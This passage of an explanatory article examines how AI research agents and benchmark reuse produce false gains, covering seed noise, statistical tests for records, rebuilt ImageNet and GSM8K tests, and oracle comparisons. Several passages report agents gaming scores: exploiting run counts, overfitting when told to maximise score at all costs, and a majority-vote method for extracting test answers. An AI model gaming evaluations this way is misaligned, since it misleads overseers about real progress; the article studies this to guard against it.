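ignoring logarithmic factors. Their own efficient attack fell short of the first term, and Acharya and Suresh found one that reaches it. In the range where this term is the larger, an agent needs about five times as many calls to get the same false gain with ten classes as with two. The range is narrow, however. It ends at around n/m calls, which for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes is only 50. After that the k/n term takes over, because an agent can do better by working out individual answers, as the linear scan does.

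Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, starting from a network with 75.1% accuracy. After 5,200 calls, an attack that used the network's predicted probabilities for all 1,000 classes had added only 0.42 points. Restricting the attack to the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. Limiting the choice to the network's two most likely answers for each of those images raised it to 3.0. So a good starting model removes much of the protection, because it turns a test with 1,000 classes into something close to a yes/no test on the hard items. A gain of 3 points is small for 5,200 calls, but not negligible next to the 4.6 points that separated the two ImageNet networks in the comparison from Recht and colleagues.

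The remaining explanations concern how analysts behave. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model an analyst as a memory that each new answer updates and that determines the next question. A "progressive" analyst has a recency bias, so the influence of old answers shrinks by a factor λ at every step. With a suitable method of answering, the error after t questions is then at most proportional to

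√(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

K acts as the length of the analyst's memory. It is 1 when λ is 0.5, 22 when λ is 0.9 and 458 when λ is 0.99. For any fixed λ, the error grows only with the square root of log t, much as it does with fixed questions. As λ approaches 1, the error returns to the worst case of √(t/n). Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for "conservative" analysts, who give early results more weight than later ones. They also show that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, behaves like one of these limited analysts in various settings. This may explain why it overfits less than one would expect from its constant reuse of the data.

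Blum and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation, which is that most scores never influence what researchers do next if they use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods also tend to have short descriptions, which leave little room for details of the test set.

### Which of these protections does an agent keep?

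When an agent edits one training script, the similarity between its models should still limit overfitting to the test set. The effect is weaker if the agent trains very different models to combine them, a common way to win Kaggle competitions.

The number of classes depends on the benchmark, and an agent usually starts from a good model. For example, a mathematics problem has endless possible answers, but if a language model puts most of its probability on two of them, the problem is effectively a choice between those two.

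The limits on memory look weakest for agents. A human researcher forgets most of last month's scores, but an agent can keep them all in a file and reread it before each step, as the architecture-research agent with the log did. In Zrnic and Hardt's terms, an agent's λ could be close to 1. An agent also makes calls faster. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in 48 hours, and 700 calls to a test set of 10,000 yes/no items would be enough for the majority vote to produce a false gain of 8.4 points.

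Feldman and colleagues thought that a well-intentioned researcher was unlikely to carry out their more effective attacks by accident, because the attacks take some sophistication. Good intentions can't be relied on in an agent rewarded only for its score, since a point gained by exploiting the test items earns the same reward as a point of real improvement. Hiding the items isn't enough to prevent this either. The majority vote works without access to them, because the agent can submit programs that give random but repeatable answers to any input.

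An agent could also overfit without attempting anything like this, by following its scores for long enough. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own agents' search for better training data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect the risk to grow as the search gets longer when the same validation set is used for both search and final selection. But the risk seems to depend a great deal on the agent's instructions and access. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting when agents had a neutral prompt and received only scores, but they saw it at 38 of 102 checkpoints when they gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score at all costs.

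## How much of a gain comes from the random seed?

In March 2026 Karpathy ran the same training command seven times in nanochat, his program for training small language models. The goal was to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in as little time as possible. The seven models scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, so four of the seven identical runs beat it.

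The seven scores average 0.2571, just high enough for a new entry on the leaderboard. Their standard deviation is 0.0052, so the average has a standard error of about 0.002. The average beat GPT-2's score by less than a third of that standard error, and would have been below it without the best run. An agent that compares two single runs of this program will see a difference of 0.005 or more about half the time, even if it changed nothing.

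### What a new seed changes

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Does a new training seed change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers the network starts from | Yes |
| Data order | The sequence in which the network reads its training data | Usually, but some programs fix the order separately |
| Dropout and augmentation | Which parts of the network switch off at each step, and how the program distorts training images | Usually |
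| Data split | Which examples go into the training and test sets | Only if the program also redraws the split |
| Hardware | The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers, and so the rounding errors | No, it varies even with the same seed |
| Sampling at evaluation | The words a language model happens to pick when it answers | No, evaluation has its own random numbers |
| Tuning | Which settings the developer or agent tries | Only if the tuning is repeated |
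| The agent's search | Which ideas the agent has and pursues | No, this takes a whole new search |

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) measured several of these sources of variation. For each source within the training procedure, the experimenters changed the seed 200 times and held everything else fixed. Resampling the training data caused the most variation, more than changing the initial weights or the data order. Retesting with new seeds on the same data therefore omits the source that was largest in those experiments.

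More recent measurements come from small language models. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for them, had agents from 18 AI models work on a version that counts training steps instead of time. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that a new seed changed the loss much more than rerunning a recipe with the same seed, which still changed the loss because GPUs are not deterministic.

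Karpathy attributes the spread in his seven runs to the same cause, and that spread was large enough to decide whether a run beat GPT-2. The metric may explain the difference, because Prime Intellect measured validation loss, which nanochat's documentation describes as less noisy than CORE. Karpathy also found that his default order for reading the data files was one of the unluckier ones, and that a different order could give slightly better results. A new seed that changed only the initial weights would not change that order.

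### How a loop collects lucky runs

Suppose that none of the changes an autoresearch agent makes has any effect and that the agent trains each version once. Every score is then a random draw from the same distribution, and the jth draw is the best so far with probability 1/j. Over 700 experiments after one baseline run, the expected number of changes that pass the keep-if-better rule is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

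The last one kept will score about 3.1 standard deviations better than the program's true average. Fixing the seed in the script doesn't prevent this, because even a small edit to the program usually changes the course of training.

After a large real gain, the loop is more likely to keep useless changes that score well by luck. The new version's score probably contains only ordinary luck, so it is easier to beat by chance than the old record was. If five large gains came at even intervals during the 700 experiments, the loop would keep about 26 useless changes as well. The number of changes an agent keeps is therefore weak evidence of how many of them work. A reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed that the last improvement in autoresearch's progress chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

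A lucky score also blocks later improvements. If the stored best score is two standard deviations too good, a change that is truly worth one standard deviation has only a 16% chance of beating it. The same change would have a 76% chance of beating a new run of the current program.

The best evidence on the 20 improvements from Karpathy's own run is how they performed on a larger model. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. Its changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Karpathy ran the new version five times, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, 0.012 above the average of the seven earlier runs, although it trained on about 8% less data per parameter. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, that difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Validation loss improved much less, from 0.71854 to 0.71808,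 so Karpathy did not shorten the training any further. He later wrote on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had cut the time to 1.65 hours.

These repeated runs tested the 20 changes together, so several could be useless or harmful if the others made up for them. Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, says that all the improvements transferred to the larger model, but that this was not a controlled study. Some of the changes have an obvious rationale. For instance, the agent found that one part of the network had no regularisation (a restraint on its weights), and that a missing multiplier made the model's attention too diffuse. Fixes like these are more likely to be real improvements than a slightly different learning rate that happened to score well once.

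Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a search in which harmful changes accumulated. Two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one got the contest's model to its target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The company then had the agents' recipes pruned by removing one component at a time. Pruning and some retuning saved about 20 steps in the best recipe, because some of its components had been making it worse. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any.

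Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can't show whether a change helps only small models. In the developer's run at O'Reilly, the biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update, because this fitted more updates into five minutes. But when Karpathy moved nanochat from 12 layers to 26, the larger model worked better with twice the batch size. An agent could repeat a small-model experiment with 100 seeds and still choose the wrong batch size for a larger model.

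### The speedrun's rule

The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the speedrun's code repository, require every new record to reach an average validation loss of 3.28 or less, with enough repeated runs to show this at p < 0.01. Contributors also may not alter the training or validation data. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official history credits four of these records to AI agents working with a human.

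At today's speeds, a record based on a single run would mean very little. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students improved the record by adding an adjustable correction to the model's attention layers. They ran each version ten times on their own machine.

| Version | Steps | Time | Average loss | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
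| Old record, stopped earlier | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Cutting 30 steps from the old record saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, a single run whose loss is one standard deviation below average by luck can reach the same loss with about 12 fewer steps. That saves 0.6 seconds, which is more than the new record's entire gain of 0.55 seconds.

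djdumpling gives p ≈ 0.0014 for the new method's lower loss compared with the old record. That value fits a different test, the one against the target of 3.28. The two average losses differ by only 0.00076, or 1.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. The record is still sound, since a contestant only has to reach the target faster, not end up with a lower loss than the previous record. The best evidence for the method itself is the comparison at 1,410 steps, where it leads the old recipe by 0.0045, or about ten standard errors.

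The p < 0.01 limit applies to each submission, however many versions the contributor tried beforehand. METR points out that failed attempts don't appear in the record history, so nobody knows how many came before each success. An agent can also keep adding runs until the p-value happens to fall below 0.01, which gives it several chances to pass and raises the true risk of a false record above 1%.

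Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit the number of runs in earlier experiments, so it fixed the number at eight in its larger study. Each record attempt trained the recipe with the same eight seeds, which the agent could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 1,000 attempts. Fixed seeds also stop an agent from resubmitting an unchanged method until it gets a lucky result. But an agent that keeps adjusting its recipe can gradually adapt it to those eight seeds, much as it can adapt to a test set.

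OpenAI's Parameter Golf, another contest for training small models, requires a minimum gain as well as statistical significance. Its guide to *record submissions* requires an improvement over the current leader of at least 0.005 nats, also supported at p < 0.01. (Nats are a unit of loss; the contest's own scores are in bits per byte.) The minimum keeps negligible improvements off the leaderboard, since even these become statistically significant with enough runs. Submissions that only make the code run faster don't need the statistical evidence.

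### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose researchers train the baseline and the candidate n times each. Statisticians call each version an *arm* of the experiment. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference is noisy too, so the true gain δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

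seeds per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ = 0.3 percentage points, a common-sized spread for a classifier's accuracy, the formula gives these numbers. (The last column applies when both arms share their seeds.)

| True gain | Seeds per arm | Shared seeds, if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 142 | 71 |
| 0.3 points | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 3 |

These seed counts are slightly too low when σ has to be estimated from a few runs. A standard t-test then needs 17 seeds per arm instead of 16, and seven instead of six. The counts also assume a single candidate. If an agent tested 150 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, each would need 40 seeds instead of 16, so screening candidates with a few seeds and running the full test only on the finalist takes far fewer runs.

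The Yale students tried each idea once, dropped about a third for clear regressions, and ran most of the rest eight times. They regarded effects below about one standard deviation as undetectable with eight runs. By the formula, eight runs per arm give only about a 50% chance of detecting a gain of one standard deviation, and an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.4 standard deviations. Confirming the difference of 0.00076 between the new method and the old record would have taken about 44 runs of each.

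Too few seeds can also make an agent discard something useful. Prime Intellect found that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their noise estimate justified it. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier after the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking, but this may be because better models are more likely to check.

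### Shared seeds and a new baseline

Using the same seeds for both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the baseline and the candidate start from the same weights and train on the data in the same order, some of the random variation affects both scores and cancels in the difference between them. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of seeds needed is (1 − ρ) times the number the formula gives.

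In 42 of Prime Intellect's runs, the agent found that repeating a recipe on one seed changed the loss very little. Several agents then rebuilt their screening around comparisons on a shared seed, which Prime Intellect says can detect smaller differences with the same compute. But low noise between repeats doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison. One recipe may happen to beat another on a particular seed, and repeating both on that seed would show the same false gain every time. Comparing them on several shared seeds would reveal this, because the gain would vary from seed to seed.

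Pairing works best if the two programs differ only in the change being tested. The Yale students set up every new architecture so that its output before the first training step was identical to the old one's. Bugs in several of their branches had made it hard to tell whether an early difference in loss was real.

The baseline needs new runs as much as the candidate does. If researchers train a candidate on 16 new seeds but compare it with one old baseline score, the gain has a standard error of 1.03σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. With 16 new runs of each, the standard error is 0.35σ. Adding only candidate runs barely helps, because the single baseline score contributes a standard error of 1σ by itself.

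Luck in the baseline's score can make a gain look larger or smaller than it is. An unlucky baseline, such as one trained with nanochat's default data order, makes an ordinary candidate look like an improvement. A baseline that won an earlier search probably has an inflated score, which hides part of the candidate's real gain. Prime Intellect's agents started from a recipe that the speedrun had accepted at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 under the company's stricter test. Measuring the agents' progress from the old figure would have understated every gain by 40 steps.

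The new seeds also have to be ones the search never used. The search chose its winner partly for its luck on the old seeds, so including them in the retest would count some of that luck as part of the gain.

### Would the agent find it again?

The same agent can pursue quite different ideas on the same task because a language model samples its words randomly. Repeating the whole search, as Ning and colleagues did on their two small tasks, measures how reliably an agent finds good methods.

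In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from papers that major AI conferences had highlighted in 2025. They removed each paper's method from its code, left the baselines in place, and asked agents to beat them with a single GPU in at most 24 hours. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times and beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run also surpassed the removed method, which came from a Spotlight paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

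The other two attempts at the same task didn't even beat the baseline, but a report on the successful run alone would show only that the agent can outdo published research. Fifteen runs are also too few to measure the success rate well. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 15 attempts is 0.2% to 32%, even if we assume that all five tasks are equally hard. Garikaparthi and colleagues found a similar gap between occasional and reliable success with Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2.

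Newer agents did better on Prime Intellect's much narrower task, but the company warns that its results vary a lot. It started at least three searches for most models, picked the best after 24 hours and continued that one if it looked promising. Eight training runs confirm that the recipe behind each record works, but the ranking of models compares only the best search from each. Many models next to each other in that ranking are no more than ten steps apart, and another three searches per model could easily reverse their order. *ResearchGym* reports the average of its three runs as well as the best, so readers can tell an agent that usually succeeds from one that succeeded once.

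## How much survived when researchers rebuilt old benchmarks?

In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to find out whether gains depended on the particular images in the old test sets, which researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the gains from one model to the next mostly survived.

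### How they chose the new images

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. Its creators took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword, because the mix of keywords affects how hard a class is to classify. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", and stealth bombers are easy to recognise. One of the researchers then picked about 9,000 new candidates from the same keywords, following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and a colleague removed unclear ones. They drew 2,000 images from the rest, matching CIFAR-10's keyword proportions and leaving out near-duplicates of its pictures.

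For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr again for photos from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained old ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure this for both old and new images. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. These 10,000 images became known as ImageNetV2.

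The researchers finished collecting the new CIFAR-10 images before running any classifiers on them, so that the classifiers' mistakes could not influence the choice of images.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues tested more than 30 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet. The models ranged from methods older than modern neural networks to the best models of 2018.

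| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
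| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The drop on ImageNet is large by the standards of the field. With five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones, which is about what the 2013 competition winner scored on the old images.

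New accuracy was close to a straight-line function of old accuracy (both in percent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. Each slope is in effect the share of a gain that survived, averaged across all the models, so each point gained on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones.

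### Why a slope above 1 counts against adaptive overfitting

The better models lost fewer points on the new images than the worse ones did. Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, because it should inflate the scores of later models most, as their designers had more old results to learn from. If a quarter of every point gained on the old test had come from fitting its particular images, each point gained there would add only 0.75 points on new images of equal difficulty, giving a slope of 0.75. If the entire gain had come from fitting, scores on the new images would not rise at all, and the slope would be zero. Harder images can lower every model's score even if all the earlier progress was real.

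The CIFAR-10 results strengthen the argument. CIFAR-10 models take much less compute to train than ImageNet models, so researchers have probably tuned them more heavily, yet CIFAR-10 has the steeper slope.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the slope can't be used to detect a loss that is the same for every model. If reusing the test set had inflated every score by three points, the whole line would shift down but its slope wouldn't change. Such a loss wouldn't affect the gain of one model over another, though, because both scores would fall by the same amount.

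I would be wary, though, of reading a slope of 1.69 as proof that newer models are more robust.

A harder test also leaves the best models more room to improve. The best CIFAR-10 model in the table lost the fewest points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate nearly doubled.

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that removes this effect. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

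accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy converts it back to a rescaled skill. On that scale, the gap between the top and bottom CIFAR-10 models in the table is 1.08 on both the old and the new images. The gap between AlexNet and PNASNet is 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new. If difficulty varies equally within both test sets, about 100% of the first gap and 94% of the second survived. These are rough figures from two pairs of models, but they fit the simpler reading of the study, that nearly all of the progress carried over.

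### What made the new images harder?

Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. About 800 of the old CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, which made most of them easy, but this had raised a typical score by only 0.6 points. Retuning a VGG network for the new CIFAR-10 images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

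Selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked an image, had a much larger effect. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos, but required more workers to have ticked each image.

| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
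| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photos, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That is about the same as the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks (then the standard image classifiers) that came after AlexNet.

The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of the matched set, so the new images should have been no harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Their explanation closely resembles selection bias, but with noisy scores for images instead of models.

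They compare it to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in one pile always lands heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. These look identical to the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many poor images, while the ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. If eight of ten workers ticked a Flickr photo, it had probably received a few more ticks than it usually would, whereas an old ImageNet image with the same eight ticks had more likely received fewer than usual.

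In a simple version of this, Engstrom and colleagues model the true selection frequencies with beta distributions, Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet and Beta(α, β) for the Flickr pool. If n workers rate each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, the share that follows the pool would be 29% with ten workers per image and 9% with 40.

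To test the idea on the real images, they had 40 workers rate each one again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, so the new images, which had scored slightly higher before, now scored 4.5 points lower. They also screened and paid their workers differently, which may explain why both averages rose. But the bias also appeared in the original ratings. When they repeated the matching with five ratings per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if their explanation is right.

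Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the new ratings uncorrected reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced it to 4.6, and a full statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. By the last estimate, harder images account for roughly 70% of the original drop. The rest could come from differences between individual workers, changes in how people judge such images, or adaptive overfitting, but the researchers couldn't separate these.

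The correction also weakens the evidence from the slope, which fell in their analysis from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09) and is no longer clearly above 1. At the low end of that range, the surviving share is 0.92, which would allow about two points of false progress over the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet. That is very little for the field as a whole, but a research agent may be reporting a smaller gain.

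A fresh sample can also repeat the old one's mistakes if it is built by the same procedure. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images fit more than one class, and 3.8% fit none. The paper reports that such errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet. A model that has learned the labellers' habits may keep its advantage on a fresh sample without being any better at recognising objects.

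### What 120 Kaggle competitions add

When a model scores lower on a rebuilt test set, it is hard to tell whether the new set is more difficult or the model overfit the old one. Kaggle mostly avoids this problem by splitting a single test set at random. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions. In most of them, the two parts differed only by chance.

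In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, private scores rose with public ones. The exception had a non-random split. Average differences between public and private accuracy were mostly within two points in either direction. The five competitions with larger gaps included one with a public test of only 90 items and one with roughly 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Based on these results, the paper suggests 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

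The results look less reassuring among the top 10% of submissions by public score. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about one percentage point. With accuracy around 55% and about 60,000 public and 139,000 private items, the two scores of a submission chosen in advance would typically differ by about 0.24 points, so the random split alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Picking submissions by public score adds some selection bias, but the paper also found that in the largest competitions, improbable gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts. This pattern fits overfitting. In a speech-recognition contest, however, the top submissions did better on the private part.

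*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, likewise finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably. Kaggle entrants use many kinds of models and data, so the encouraging result from ImageNet isn't limited to image classifiers. But a one-point error among the top scores is enough to reverse a close contest.

### Rebuilt tests for language models

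Language models can also be contaminated, meaning that the internet text they trained on included the test questions. A contaminated model can score well on an old benchmark even if nobody tuned it on the scores.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, matching the number of steps in the old ones. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. After a further audit, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the new set GSM1k.

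They also compared how difficult people found the old and new problems, a check that Engstrom and colleagues' findings suggest is worth doing. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Even so, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, showed little or no drop. An eight-point lead on GSM8K could therefore disappear on new problems, whereas the ranking on ImageNet stayed stable. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their high scores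 came mainly from gaming the benchmark. Those models are probably the closest parallel to an agent whose only goal is a higher score.

Contamination explains only part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test questions tended to lose more on the new ones (p = 0.03), but there were clear exceptions. One of the most overfit models assigned the old questions a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their training data included a few of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also overfit by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

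The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

*VeRA* (2026) fits this explanation. It generated fresh variants of old problems and tested 16 models on both. Accuracy didn't clearly fall on GSM8K, where all 16 models scored highly. It fell by an average of 14.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics contest for American high-school students, and every model did worse. The drop was half as large on the other year of AIME problems, which had been public for less time. These variants are a weaker test than GSM1k because each one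 keeps the structure of an old problem.

Contamination can also change which model comes first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination has worsened sharply and now affects base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The paper adjusts benchmark scores for leaked questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one version of the adjustment moved ERNIE-5.5-Flash from first of four models to last, lowering its score from 98.0% to 92.7% while barely changing the other three scores.

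### Could a rebuilt test confirm an agent's gain?

Bertran and colleagues, who study research agents, cite the ImageNet and Kaggle results as evidence that heavy reuse of a benchmark often does little harm. But the ImageNet slope comes from models up to 60 points apart, built by many research groups over about a decade. An agent can make hundreds of evaluation calls in two days, and the gains it keeps are often a few tenths of a point.

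Even 10,000 new images are too few to check gains that small. At an accuracy of 72.2%, the standard error of a single score is

√(0.722 × 0.278/10,000) = 0.0045, or 0.45 points

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share d of n images, the standard error of a small gain is about √(d/n). Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models differed in this way on an average of 15% of the old images. Two versions of one agent's program would probably differ on fewer. Like the seed calculation, the table assumes a test at the 5% significance level that detects a real gain 80% of the time.

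| Images on which only one model is right | Standard error with 10,000 images | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time | Images needed to detect 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 points | 0.63 points | 44,000 |
| 10% | 0.32 points | 0.89 points | 87,000 |
| 15% | 0.39 points | 1.08 points | 131,000 |

PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old images, and the two tied on the new ones. The standard error was 0.39 points, so the tie is compatible with a true lead of up to about 0.8 points for either network. PNASNet's lead may have been luck on the old images, or it may be real but too small for the new test to detect.

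Measuring how much of a gain was false takes even more data. To tell whether a gain of 0.3 points survived in full or only by half, a test has to detect a difference of 0.15 points, which takes four times as many images as the last column lists. Even for very similar models, that is about 174,000 images, more than three times the size of ImageNet's validation set. A rebuilt test is more useful for checking an agent's total progress. If 20 changes together appear to add five points, 10,000 fresh images are enough to show whether most of that total is real, but not which changes produced it.

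## Do research agents overfit the data they search on?

Rebuilt benchmarks measure how much a whole field has overfit a test set over many years. To measure overfitting by a single agent, researchers can keep every candidate it produced and score them all on data it never saw. Studies that did this in 2025 and 2026 found that agents often submit a candidate that is worse than their best one. The first large study attributed this to overfitting. A later study, by many of the same researchers, attributed it to unreliable scoring and found little sign of overfitting after they fixed the scoring.

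### What an oracle would choose

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark that checks whether an agent's submission would have won a medal. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, and scored its own candidate solutions by five-fold cross-validation. This method splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been the test set and averages the scores. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its runs.

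An agent submits the candidate with the best validation score. Toledo and colleagues compared this with an *oracle* that submits the one with the best test score from the same candidates, which no real contestant could do. The oracle's medal rate was higher than the agent's by 9 to 13 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, and by 9 to 11.6 points according to its detailed results.

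A second oracle used test scores to guide the search as well as to make the final choice. It gained 9.4 points with an agent based on tree search, 12.4 with an evolutionary one, and 15 and 16.6 with two greedy agents, which always build on their current best candidate. For the first two agents, the entire gain came from the final choice. Their searches had already found better candidates, but selecting by validation score missed them. For the greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gain. The rest came from guiding the search, probably because a greedy agent that picks the wrong candidate early builds all its later ones on it.

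The paper calls this systematic overfitting, but an oracle would have an advantage even without overfitting. Suppose an agent produces 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 1,000 items. The agent's choice scores 80% on average. The oracle picks the candidate with the highest test score, which averages 82.8% if the candidates' errors are independent, or 81.8% if they have a correlation of 0.6, as the ImageNet models did. On fresh items, the oracle's choice would also average 80%. Medals can magnify this difference, since a small change in score may move a submission across a threshold.

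The second oracle has another advantage, because its search can adapt to the test set. A fairer comparison would split the test items in half, choose the candidate by its score on one half, and report its score on the other.

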